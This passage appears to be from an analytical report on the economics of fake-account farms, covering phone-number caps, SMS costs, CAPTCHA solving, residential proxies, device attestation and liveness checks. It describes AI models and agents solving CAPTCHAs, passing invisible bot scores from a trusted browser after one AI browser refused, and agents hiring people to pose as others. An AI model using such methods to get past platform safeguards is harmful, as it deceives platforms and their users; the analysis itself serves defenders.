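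Capping the number of accounts per phone number suited ordinary phone companies much better than banning their numbers. More than 1,000 carriers had supplied numbers for abusive accounts, and the top ten supplied the numbers for half of those accounts. But at seven of the eight most abused carriers, at least 91% of registrations were legitimate. Refusing their numbers would have shut out at least ten honest users for every fake account. Limiting each number to one account affected an honest user only if someone else had already used the number.

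Thomas and colleagues had no comparison group, and Google made several changes at once, so the study cannot show how much of the price recovery came from the cap. Sellers who charged more than $150 per thousand kept their prices steady while other prices fell, which suggests that the free numbers mainly helped sellers at the cheap end of the market. Still, the price fell when sellers found cheap numbers and rose when Google took them away, and two such changes are less likely to be a coincidence than one.

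The researchers also found that account sellers typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. If a platform verified the same number by text again a week later, many sellers would have to regain access to it or lose the account. Some honest users who had changed their number would also fail the check.

### Price as a measure of a defence

A platform can count the fake accounts it removes but not the ones it misses. More removals could mean either that detection has improved or that attackers have created more accounts. The market price of fake accounts is useful because it comes from outside the platform. When sellers find a cheaper way past a check, competition pushes the price down, even if the platform hasn't noticed. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend watching prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

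A fall in account prices can understate how badly a check has failed. The free numbers cut the cost of a phone number to almost nothing, but accounts became only 30–40% cheaper. Sellers had other costs and presumably kept some of the saving as profit.

A price can also fall because a defence has improved. If a platform starts to remove accounts sooner, buyers will pay less for each one. If Google removed accounts as quickly as it removed the first purchased batch, a buyer who paid $85 for a thousand would have 320 left after a month, at about 27 cents each. To tell the two causes apart, a platform could buy accounts regularly, record how long they last and track the price per day of use. For example, accounts bought at $85 per thousand that lasted 26 days on average would each cost about a third of a cent per day.

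### What a cap misses

Maleki and colleagues model one platform at a time and leave sharing between platforms for future work. This is a serious gap for phone numbers, because vendors of verification codes make their money by using the same SIM card on many platforms.

Suppose a $3 SIM card can verify five accounts on each of 100 platforms. If a vendor uses it to verify all 500, the card costs 0.6 cents per account. If one platform lowers its limit to one account per number, the card can still verify 496 accounts, and the average cost hardly changes. If all 100 platforms do so, the cost rises to 3 cents per account, which is still very little.

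A cap does make accounts harder to supply on the platform that sets it. With a cap of one account per card, a vendor needs 5,000 cards to supply 5,000 accounts there, instead of 1,000 cards at five accounts each, and it can charge more if it doesn't have enough. But a large vendor may already have enough, as in the Latvian case, where 40,000 cards were active. Platforms could get around this problem by pooling their records of which numbers people have used, but they would then learn where else their users have accounts.

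#### People who share a number

Low caps also affect people who share a phone. On its help page *Verify your account*, Google confirms that it limits the number of accounts per phone number, but it does not publish the limit. It advises people whose number it rejects to borrow one from a friend or relative. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain services* gives the same advice about devices used too often for verification.

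Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, encountered such limits when they created test accounts in late 2022. Google let them use each number for two accounts. Amazon required a different number for each account, and removing a number from one account did not free it for another. At the 2014 prices, a cap of two accounts per number would remove the saving from 42-cent cards, but with 14-cent cards it would still leave an overestimate of 1.92. Under the same cap, a family of four with one phone could not each have an account unless they could borrow another number.

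Restricting whole groups of numbers can be harder on honest users. The News International's *Google restricts new account creation for Iranian users* (2026) describes reports that Google was rejecting some Iranian numbers at registration. Borrowing a relative's phone is unlikely to help if that number has the same country code.

### What platforms pay for texts

SMS verification also costs platforms money. Whittaker and Lund (2023), in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, report that Signal, a non-profit messaging app, was spending about $6 million a year to send registration codes by text or voice call. That was more than 40% of its infrastructure budget and about twice what it paid for servers. They believe phone companies have raised their rates because apps have no choice but to pay.

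Some of the money paid for verification texts goes to fraudsters. Whittaker and Lund describe toll fraud, in which a network operator shares its revenue with someone who generates extra texts and calls. Priezkalns's *Google Stops Demanding Users Give a Phone Number for SMS 2FA* describes bots that create accounts only to trigger paid codes. These fraudsters make money from the attempt itself, so the account doesn't need to last or even work. Elon Musk has claimed that X once paid $60 million for bogus verification texts, according to Infopackets' *Google: SMS Text Security Codes No Longer Secure*.

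Meta wants to replace texted codes with a check by the phone company. *The Promise of Phone Number Silent Authentication APIs* (Singh, Naveh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an app contacts the mobile operator over the phone's data connection, and the operator recognises the SIM card and confirms the number to the platform. Operators charge for every text whether or not the user completes verification, but they could charge for this check only when it succeeds, which would remove the profit from fake requests.

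The check fails if the phone isn't using mobile data, which cuts coverage by about half. When it can run, it works well. *The Dawn of a New Era for Authentication*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that Meta had a success rate of 80–95% with the check, compared with 60–75% for texted codes in the best markets.

The main difference for a code vendor is that the phone creating the account must hold the SIM card, so the vendor could no longer serve a distant customer by passing on a six-digit code. But the check does not verify that a real person owns the card, so a farm that keeps its own SIM cards in its own phones could still pass.

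### When the user sends the text

Google has instead reversed the direction of some verification texts. In February 2025 it announced that people would scan a QR code with their phone rather than type in a code. The phone would then confirm its number with the carrier, in some cases by sending a text to Google (Android Authority, *Google shares details on its plan to ditch SMS codes*, 2025). Google cited phishing and the fraudulent generation of paid texts as its reasons.

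By February 2026, people were encountering the new check when they tried to register. Users in a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Google account registration now requires sending an SMS via phone*, said Google seems to require it mainly for registrations it considers risky. Google still lists account creation among the reasons it might text someone a code, so the old method has not disappeared. Dent (2026), in *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans*, reported a further expansion of SMS verification on 30 November.

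The change moves the cost of the text message from Google to the user. According to Google's help page, users will probably pay their standard text rate, which is nothing extra for someone whose plan includes texts. Fraudsters can also no longer earn money by making Google send texts.

Account farms now need numbers that can send texts as well as receive them, which rules out public websites that only display incoming messages. Larger vendors can still operate because SIM boxes can send texts, but their costs may rise. In the model, c includes the price of an outgoing text because each account must send its own. If a text cost 5 cents, an account that shared a 14-cent card with four others would cost 8.4 cents instead of 3.4 cents, and the overestimate would fall from 4.32 to 2.34. A farm whose cards came with free texts would pay nothing extra.

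Ofcom's limit on texts from pay-as-you-go cards could also begin to affect account verification. It would have little effect on a vendor who sent a few verification texts a day from each card, but it would slow one who tried to use a new card on hundreds of platforms at once. For now, the limit would affect verification only on Google and any other platform that adopts the same method.

If the new check raises vendors' costs, the price of verifying a Google account should rise relative to prices for platforms that still text a code. The comparison would have to account for Google's use of both methods, since vendors may mostly sell Google registrations that still use a texted code.

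Some honest users have had trouble with the new check. *Google QR/SMS Verification Requires User to Text Random Number* (keepcrackingon, 2026), a post on the British parenting forum Mumsnet, described a request to text a code to an ordinary-looking UK mobile number. The user thought the request looked "dodgy" and did not send the code. On the forum of the mobile operator Smarty, MichaelPh_88902 (2026) reported that the phone produced the message but could not deliver it. Google could make the request look less suspicious by publishing the numbers it uses, though scammers could then copy the format more easily.

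## CAPTCHAs, network addresses and devices

Besides a phone number, an account farm needs a solved CAPTCHA, an internet address and what looks like a separate phone or computer. These have usually cost much less than the phone number. AI models can now solve most CAPTCHAs, but they cannot supply a home internet connection or a real phone.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs can stop software but have never stopped people paid to solve them. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that one solving service charged $1 for about 1,000 solutions, billed only for correct answers and claimed a success rate of at least 80%. Its workers in China, India and Eastern Europe earned pennies an hour.

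By the 2014 Google study, the price of human CAPTCHA solving had fallen to $0.70 per thousand. Thomas and colleagues found that Google had shown a CAPTCHA in 56% of the registrations they examined and had received a correct answer 96% of the time, which suggested that people were solving them. Solving software cost $30 a month and got half the answers wrong. Even ignoring those errors, software was cheaper than people only for a farm that needed more than about 43,000 solutions a month.

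Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that CAPTCHAs should be judged in economic terms, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what they protect. They concluded that CAPTCHAs were still useful because a little friction for attackers lets a platform rely less on heavier checks, which cost more and annoy more of its honest users.

That friction was already small in 2014. A solved CAPTCHA cost 0.07 cents, about half a percent of the 14.57 cents that a farm paid for a Google account with its own phone code. It mattered more for accounts that needed no phone check. Webmail accounts sold for $5 to $8 per thousand, so the CAPTCHA made up 9–14% of their price.

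CAPTCHAs take up honest users' time. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) found that average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type of CAPTCHA, with 18 seconds for Google's image test, reCAPTCHA. If someone's time is worth $10 an hour, 18 seconds is worth 5 cents, about 70 times what a CAPTCHA-solving farm paid a worker for the same answer.

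#### How well models solve them

Programs built for particular puzzles matched people before general-purpose models did. Searles and colleagues compared their human results with published results for bots and found that bots were right 85–100% of the time, while people were right 50–85% of the time. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer found in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their bot needed no more puzzles than a person to pass.

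General-purpose models can attempt a puzzle type without special training, and they have improved quickly. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of a set of 20 modern types and that every AI agent fell far short. The best agent cost $66.40 for one run through the set. By December, *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 solved about 60% on the first try across 18 types. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types, and the best solved 90%. These figures do not form a single trend because the test sets differ. However, a 60% success rate is already enough for most purposes, since a solver with that rate passes within three tries 94% of the time if attempts are independent.

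The most direct test on a live service cost almost nothing to run. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two small, free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 463 of 500 reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%). A successful session took a median of 57 seconds and three puzzles. The researchers also gave the puzzles to a commercial AI assistant with plain-language instructions. It solved 95.5% of one type and 50.5% of the other, but averaged 38 or 84 seconds per puzzle, so some live sessions expired before it finished.

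Commercial solving services are still in business. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, and all of them passed reCAPTCHA's image and checkbox tests every time. Some returned answers in under ten seconds, which suggests that they have automated the work too.

| Solver | Cost per 1,000 puzzles | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, 2014 | $0.70 | 96% | Thomas and colleagues |
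| Solving services, 2026 | $0.10–$5.00 | 100% on reCAPTCHA image tests | Ousat and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Under $100 per 1,000 solved | Often above 80% on easier types | Wang and colleagues |
| AI assistant, 2026 | $150–$268 | 95.5% or 50.5%, by type | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
| Free models on a laptop, 2026 | Electricity only | 92.6% of sessions | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |

Solving a CAPTCHA with the assistant cost at least 200 times as much as paying a worker to solve one in 2014. An agent that registers accounts would therefore spend less by sending the puzzle to a small model or a solving service than by solving it itself.

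CAPTCHAs already did almost nothing to deter established farms. At the 2014 price, free solutions would save a farm $7 on 10,000 accounts. CAPTCHAs could still deter casual attackers who would not write a program or open an account with a solving service. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's assistant needed no code from its user, so that barrier is disappearing too. The loss is larger for sites that have no other check, such as small forums with a comment form.

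#### Harder puzzles

The models in these studies still could not reliably solve some puzzles. Success rates stayed below 20% on six of the 18 types that Wang and colleagues tested, mostly because those puzzles required exact positions or careful counting. When the researchers redesigned an easy puzzle to make similar demands, the leading models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 27 new types built on the same principle. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and its run cost $3,122. The paper concludes that attacks on such puzzles would be prohibitively expensive, but its own figures for a cheaper model weaken that argument. The pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 solved eight puzzles, at about $390 each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% in a longer run that cost $6.50,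 or less than 50 cents per solved puzzle. The puzzles would keep out that model only on a site that also limited retries.

Newer models may do better. A puzzle that no model could solve would bring back the market in human solving, because paid workers can solve any puzzle that most people can. At a wage of $1 an hour, a puzzle that takes 31 seconds would cost about 0.9 cents per account, and each honest user would also have to spend half a minute on it.

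#### Judging the visit instead of the answer

Platforms can also look at how the visitor solves the puzzle. Song and colleagues simulated this by rejecting correct answers that did not come with a plausible series of clicks and movements. The agent that had scored highest without this check fell from 88% to 23.8% on the same puzzle types, and the best of the eight agents tested with it reached 45%. The rules were written for a benchmark, so real systems may be stricter or more lenient.

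Many websites have dropped the puzzle. An invisible system scores each visit from the browser, its history and the visitor's behaviour, and the site decides what score to accept. Ousat and colleagues found 35,786 popular sites using one of four leading bot defences, and 67% of those used Google's invisible version of reCAPTCHA. Solving services succeeded against it only 23% of the time on average, with rates ranging from zero to 63%, presumably because they sell puzzle answers, which don't address how the system scores a visit.

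An AI agent makes the visit itself. Most of the ready-made agents in the study failed the invisible test, and one AI browser refused the task under its safety policy. But when the researchers ran agents in a browsing environment that the system already trusted, every login an agent completed also passed the test. This held for all four language models they tried, and the same environment kept working on later attempts.

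The operator therefore pays once for a trusted environment and spreads the cost over many attempts. A sharing cap, which limits how many registrations a platform accepts from one trusted environment, could help here too and would rarely affect an honest user.

### Network addresses

A platform can look up which company an internet address belongs to. Few people browse from a data centre, so a platform can refuse data-centre addresses without losing many real users. Home and mobile addresses are harder to refuse. Mobile operators in particular often put many customers behind one address, so a platform that blocks the address blocks all of those customers.

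Residential proxy networks sell access to these connections by relaying traffic through devices in other people's homes. Bots increasingly use these networks to get past commercial defences, according to earlier research reviewed in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

A network needs its code running on millions of home devices to supply the addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes how the code gets there. Some smart TVs and streaming boxes come with it preinstalled. In other cases, people download an app with proxy code hidden inside, or one that offers to pay them for "unused bandwidth". Websites may then start blocking the owners' addresses, and intruders may reach other devices on their home networks.

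#### What addresses cost

In 2014, $250 a month bought access to 15,000 to 30,000 proxy addresses, according to Thomas and colleagues. That is 0.8 to 1.7 cents per address. The farms in their study used each address for fewer than 20 accounts. At ten accounts per address, the proxies cost less than a fifth of a cent per account.

The cost rises if a platform forces farms to use addresses faster. Suppose it bans the address after every attempt, and 21% of attempts succeed, as with the worse of the two phone-number providers the Cambridge team tested. Each account then takes nearly five addresses, which together cost 4 to 8 cents, at least 50 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. The bans would also affect anyone else who shares those addresses.

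Nobody appears to publish an index of current proxy prices like the one for phone codes. Sellers of residential traffic commonly charge by the gigabyte, so operators keep paying for the address after they register an account. In a hypothetical example, traffic costs $3 per gigabyte, and an account uses 10 megabytes to register and 20 megabytes a day afterwards. The traffic for registration costs 3 cents, but a month of activity costs $1.80, far more than most phone codes.

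An AI agent doesn't lower the price of that traffic and may use more of it. A script can request just the data it needs, but an agent that reads web pages as a person does also has to load the pictures and layout.

#### What the takedowns did

Google moved against two of the largest networks in 2026. In January it acted to remove the first network's web domains, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). More than 550 groups that Google tracks had used that network in a single week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Adam Dubois of the trade site Proxyway, which earns commission on links, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the network would probably lose over nine million devices. The network's owner controlled or had ties to more than a dozen brands, so a customer who switched sellers may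 have stayed on the same network.

In July, Google and the FBI acted against a second network, which Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated at two million or more devices. Google disabled the accounts that the network used to control devices and set Android's built-in protection to disable apps containing the network's code. Google says the action cut the number of available devices by millions.

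After the January takedown, operators that lost devices began buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, so a damaged network could seem unaffected to its customers. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected suppliers to have a lasting effect.

Google published no prices with either action, so the effect on what customers pay is unknown. An operator that has to buy from a rival has higher costs and will probably pass some of them on. In the example above, doubling the price would add only 3 cents to a registration but $1.80 to a month of activity. Takedowns should therefore raise the cost of long-running accounts more than that of accounts a spammer uses for a day.

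### Devices

A platform that limits accounts per device has to recognise the device. Device fingerprinting does this by combining details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware into a profile. All of these details come from software, so other software can fake them.

Farms that need phones can use real ones or emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Apps can look for differences between the two. *ARAP* (2024), a study of how Android apps resist analysis, notes that an emulated phone usually has no real mobile service and may report different hardware from a real phone.

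There are no good public figures for what phone farms or emulated phones cost. Adding an emulated phone takes a little more computing power, while a real phone has to be bought, charged and eventually replaced. The operator can choose whichever is cheaper as long as the platform cannot reliably tell them apart.

#### A chip that vouches for the phone

Hardware attestation is a way to tell them apart, using a chip in the device to show that the device is genuine and unmodified. *I-HITL* (2026), a proposal for keeping people in control of what agents do, describes the process on Android. The phone creates a cryptographic key inside secure hardware, and the key never leaves that hardware. The phone then sends the platform a certificate for the key, and the platform follows a chain of signatures back to Google. Google also signs a separate message stating whether it recognises the app and the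 device.

Better software does not lower the cost of passing this check. A model could help an operator imitate every setting of a phone, but the emulated phone would still lack a key certified by Google. The operator therefore needs real phones, and how many depends on the number of accounts the platform allows on each phone.

That limit determines how much the phone adds to the cost of an account. Suppose a used phone costs $60 and lasts two years, and each account survives for 30 days.

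| Platform's limit per phone | Accounts in two years | Phone cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| Five at a time | 120 | $0.50 |
| One at a time | 24 | $2.50 |
| Five in total | 5 | $12.00 |
| One in total | 1 | $60.00 |

Even the loosest limit costs five times as much as a typical phone code for X or Instagram, but it might not stop a profitable operation. The conversational account in the earlier made-up example earned $0.38 a day after costs, or $11.40 over 30 days. At that rate, it would cover a phone cost of $2.50 within a week but would be just short of covering $12 after 30 days.

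The table overstates the cost for an operation that uses the same phones on many platforms. If 20 platforms each allowed one account per phone over the phone's lifetime, the phone would cost $3 per account. An operator who rents phones or controls other people's phones might also pay less than the purchase price.

Lifetime limits also create problems for honest people. Someone who buys a second-hand phone could find that its previous owner had used up the allowance. The platform would also need a lasting way to recognise each phone, which is a privacy risk. *Scrappy* (2023) proposes limits that rely on a device's secure hardware but are designed to protect privacy.

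#### What attestation cannot show

Attestation confirms that the phone is real but not that a person is using it. An AI agent can operate a genuine phone, which would cut a phone farm's labour costs but not its hardware costs. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) also reports that current systems check an app when it starts but not while it runs.

A platform can also require a fingerprint or face scan each time the phone uses its key. According to *I-HITL*, an agent cannot simulate a scan in software because the sensor sends its reading straight to the secure hardware. A farm would then need a person present for every check, though one worker could presumably serve many phones.

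Attestation depends on the keys staying secret. *Scrappy* warns that many phones may share the key that proves their serial numbers. An attacker who extracted that key could vouch for phones that do not exist, so each extra device would cost almost nothing. AI could make this extraction easier by helping attackers find flaws in the secure hardware. Google can revoke the keys of compromised devices, as *Aegon* (2026) notes, but an honest owner of an affected phone would then fail the check too.

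#### Who gets shut out

Ousat and colleagues recommend attestation because it ties trust to something an attacker cannot copy to another machine. Few Android apps used the most direct form of it in 2025. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for 0.98% of the keys they created. That was still a large increase on 2021, when an earlier study found that only five of 112,886 sampled apps used it.

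In April 2026, Google announced a new CAPTCHA challenge that asks suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with a phone, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. This is separate from the QR code in Google's SMS check. Google describes the challenge as AI-resistant and says it proves a human is present. Requiring a phone raises the cost of an attempt, but a phone alone cannot prove that a person is holding it.

The check requires an iPhone or iPad running version 15 or later of Apple's software, or an Android device with a recent version of Google Play Services. Android phones without Google's software fail by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). Some of their owners removed that software to avoid being tracked. People with an older phone or no smartphone cannot pass either, even when browsing on a computer.

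Google calls the phone check experimental and currently offers a picture or audio puzzle to anyone who cannot complete it. As long as that option remains, a farm can pay a fraction of a cent to have the puzzle solved instead of buying a phone. If Google removed the puzzle option, the farm would need phones, but so would every honest visitor the system flagged as suspicious.

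## Proving that a real person is behind an account

Even a genuine phone doesn't prove that anyone is holding it. Platforms that want evidence of a person can ask for it in four main ways.

A document check looks for signs of forgery in a photo of an identity document, such as a passport. Many platforms also compare the document's portrait with a selfie. A liveness check tests whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than to a photograph or other copy (Rijo, *Explaining liveness detection*, 2026). A device biometric, such as Apple's Face ID or Touch ID, matches the face or fingerprint on the user's phone and sends the platform only the result. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is one real person, designed not to reveal which person.

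### Presence, uniqueness and control

A platform may want to know whether a person is present, whether that person already has other accounts, and whether the same person will be running the account next month. No single check establishes all three.

| Check | Is a person present? | Is it one account per person? | Does that person run the account later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document alone | No | Yes, if the platform refuses documents it has seen before | No |
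| Selfie video | Yes, for a few seconds | Only if the platform compares faces across accounts | Only if it asks again and compares the faces |
| Device biometric | Yes, for a moment | No, because the platform never sees the face | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, on the day of enrolment | Yes, for each issuer | No, unless each use needs a new face check |

Account farms depend on the gap in the last column, because they hand over the account after someone has passed the check. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said only that Face ID "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far".

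### What platforms ask for

In October 2026, X added a liveness check for accounts that its systems flag as possibly automated. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that users must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X plans a third option, waving a hand in front of the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026) reports that flagged accounts must complete the test. X does not appear to have published how many accounts it has checked or how many failed.

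Because the user chooses the method, the check is only as strong as the option that is easiest to pass. X could compare selfie videos to find one face behind many accounts, but Face ID gives X nothing to compare. The cost to an operation also depends on how often X flags its accounts. If X flags one in five and each check costs the operator $1, the average is 20 cents per account. An AI agent should trigger fewer checks than a script if it behaves more like a person.

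Reddit announced a similar policy in March 2026. It applies to accounts that show signs of automated posting, and Reddit may restrict those that fail verification, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The verification methods are Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on the user's device. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that age-verification laws may also require Reddit to use identity documents in the UK, Australia and some US states, though Reddit would rather not.

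Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes verification by selfie video, government ID and vouching, as well as by phone number and device. Google uses the selfie or ID to check both that the user is a real person and that they have not broken its rules on another account. Someone it links to an earlier violation must win an appeal before continuing. A person who rents out their face to an account farm may therefore be unable to do so again, and could also lose their own access. Vouching also puts a real person's account at risk, because Google may restrict the voucher's account if the newcomer misbehaves. People who decline to verify keep their accounts but lose features that spammers often abuse.

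If Meta suspects that someone else has got into an account, it may ask for a video selfie and, with the user's permission, compare it with the account's photos, according to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. Google now offers a related check for people locked out of their accounts. Users record their face from several angles in advance, according to Biometric Update's *Google adds selfie biometrics, liveness for account recovery*. Such checks could make accounts harder to sell, but only if the platform has a genuine earlier picture of the owner.

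Document checks have also spread beyond banks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asks some users for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

### How often forgeries pass

Some of the best independent figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems that validate ID documents. The testers used genuine Maryland and California IDs, along with fakes from the department's investigators.

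Five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine IDs. Only one system did well on both measures. One system accepted 13.8% of the fakes, so a forger would succeed about once in every seven tries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

Vendors were better at matching a selfie to the portrait on a document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards. But a match is useful only if the document is genuine, so vendors' weaker performance at checking documents limits the whole process.

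The department also tested 18 liveness systems against fakes shown to the camera. Active systems require the user to do something, while passive ones only analyse the picture. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, compared with three of the six active ones, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

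Those tests did not cover deepfakes fed directly into the video stream. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested their own active system against such attacks, using two publicly available tools that swap a person's face in real time.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive system, US test | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active system that met every minimum, US test | 3.3% | 4.8% |
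| Active system that stopped every attack, US test | 0% | About 6% |
| Research system against live face swaps | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The rates in the last row represent two of 72 attacks and four of 36 genuine sessions, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower. All six volunteers came from the same broad ethnic group, and the results exclude sessions that timed out.

Firc and colleagues also measured how much asking for random gestures helps detect attacks. Given one attack and one genuine session, their detector rated the attack as more suspicious 88% of the time when people sat still and 99% of the time when they moved. Changes of expression made no clear difference, and covering part of the face made one of the tools harder to detect. Attackers took a median of 3.6 seconds to respond with one tool and 4.0 seconds with the other, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users.

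Weak liveness checks do much worse. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), a deepfake made with a free tool passed a simple test for blinking and eye movement. It failed a second test that looked for the faint noise pattern each camera leaves in its pictures. The researchers wrote the simple test themselves, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

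A low acceptance rate gives little protection if attackers can keep trying. At 2.8%, a forger would need an average of 36 attempts to succeed. Google makes users wait 30 days after two failed selfie videos. If attempts were independent, only 5.5% of forged accounts would pass within two tries, so the operation would need about 18 accounts for each one that passed. At 10 cents per account, registration alone would cost $1.80 for each passing account. The limit also hurts honest users, because someone whose face or camera causes one failure will probably fail again.

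### What a verified identity costs

Stolen identities are cheap. *Dark web sells UK ID packs to bypass bank biometrics* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the anti-money-laundering project AMLTRIX found typical asking prices of $30 to $35 for a full set of UK identity details. AMLTRIX's researchers looked at 25 markets and forums over five days and tried to exclude scams and police traps. The findings do not show how often the packs work.

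A buyer can also use one identity at several companies. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026), from an association of US credit-union supervisors, warns that criminals can reuse a stolen identity to open multiple accounts. If a $30 pack works on ten platforms, it costs $3 per account. Refusing to accept the same document twice doesn't prevent this unless platforms share records with each other.

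Ready-made verified accounts usually cost more, at least in finance. Crypto Investigators' *Verified Crypto Account Listings Proliferate on the Dark Web* reports prices of $20 to $2,650 for accounts at crypto exchanges and online banks. The crypto exchange MEXC cites an estimate of $150 to $500 from the security company ZeroFox. These prices partly reflect what a criminal can do with a bank account, so they are a poor guide to the cost of verifying a social media account.

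The fraud-detection company Resistant AI tried buying a verified bank account to see how the trade works. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) explains that vendors often sell the login together with linked email or social media accounts and the documents used to open it. If the bank later asks for one of those documents again, the buyer will already have it.

Other sellers recruit people to do the verification. CoinGeek's *Scammers turn to KYC actors for hire to target Web3 investors* describes research by the security company CertiK, which found that markets for fake identity checks had more than 500,000 members and prices of a few dollars. Accounts with no identity check can cost far less. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid online workers $251.90 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. The workers could not use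 accounts for which YouTube had requested phone verification.

Hiring someone to pose as a false identity for weeks costs much more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents can post jobs for people. One advertisement offered a native English speaker $60 an hour for about 30 hours to attend interviews and talk to colleagues as someone else. A related job received 72 applications.

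### Forging a face and renting a person

AI lowers the price of forgery much more than the price of a person's cooperation. Once a forger has a method that works, they can use it many times. In March 2026, someone advertised a way past selfie checks for $350, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a KYC authentication bypass method* (2026). The advertisement doesn't prove that the method worked. Suppose it did, and each successful account cost another 40 cents. The average cost per account would be $3.90 for 100 accounts and 44 cents for 10,000. Better AI could lower both the price of the method and the added cost of each account, but the $350 method would become useless once platforms learned to detect it.

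Renting people to pass verification offers no such discount. If each person can verify once per platform and charges w dollars, a campaign of n accounts costs n × w dollars, however capable its agents are. The table below compares possible prices with the daily profits from the earlier made-up examples, which were $0.38 for an account that an agent uses to hold conversations and $0.02 for one that only clicks "like".

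| Price per person (w) | Cost of 10,000 accounts | Days to recover, conversation | Days to recover, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.11 | $1,100 | 1 | 6 |
| $0.50 | $5,000 | 2 | 25 |
| $5 | $50,000 | 14 | 250 |
| $30 | $300,000 | 79 | 1,500 |

If accounts last 30 days, a price of $5 stops the seller of likes but not the operator of conversational accounts, while a price of $30 stops both. So an agent cannot reduce the price, w, but it may make an account valuable enough to justify paying it.

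The calculation assumes that the platform can enforce one verification per person. If it only checks that someone is present, the operator can pay the same worker to verify repeatedly. The active system that met every minimum in the US test took an average of 23 seconds, so at $2 an hour, a worker's time would cost 1.3 cents per account. If each person can verify only once, the operator has to find a new person for each account and persuade them to give up their own chance to verify.

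Requiring a real person behind each account also removes most of the benefit of sharing phone numbers. In the model by Maleki and colleagues, putting five accounts on each 14-cent SIM card cut the cost of an account by 77%. If each account also needed its own real person, at $5 per person, the same sharing would save only about 2%.

People can still sell the same identity for use on many platforms, as vendors do with SIM cards. Someone who wants $20 for an afternoon's work could verify on 20 platforms at $1 each. But w should rise as a campaign grows, because it will run out of people willing to accept the lowest price. A campaign that needs identities from one country must also pay what people there ask, unless it can use stolen identities, whose price has little to do with wages because their owners receive nothing.

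Agents could make it cheaper to recruit real people. In seven of the jobs in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, an automated system told workers to phone an organisation and then collected their reports without human review. A similar system could find people, give them instructions and pay them. This would replace a human manager, but not the people being hired.

The operator may have to pay the same person more than once. If a platform repeats a face check every month and the person charges $1 each time, the account costs about 3 cents more a day to run, which is more than the daily profit of the "like" account. The operator also has to keep in touch with thousands of people who could refuse, raise their price or take the account back.

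### Personhood credentials

Repeated face checks would require platforms to keep a great deal of biometric data. A personhood credential tries to enforce one account per person without keeping so much of it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue for these credentials in *Personhood credentials* (2024) on the grounds that AI can imitate people online but cannot turn up in person to enrol. Their two main requirements are that an issuer should give each person at most one credential and that nobody should be able to use it to track that person from one site to another.

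In such a system, a person proves once to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that they are real and have not enrolled before. Their device then creates a different pseudonym for each platform. A platform can tell when someone tries to open a second account with the same credential, but two platforms cannot work out that they share a user.

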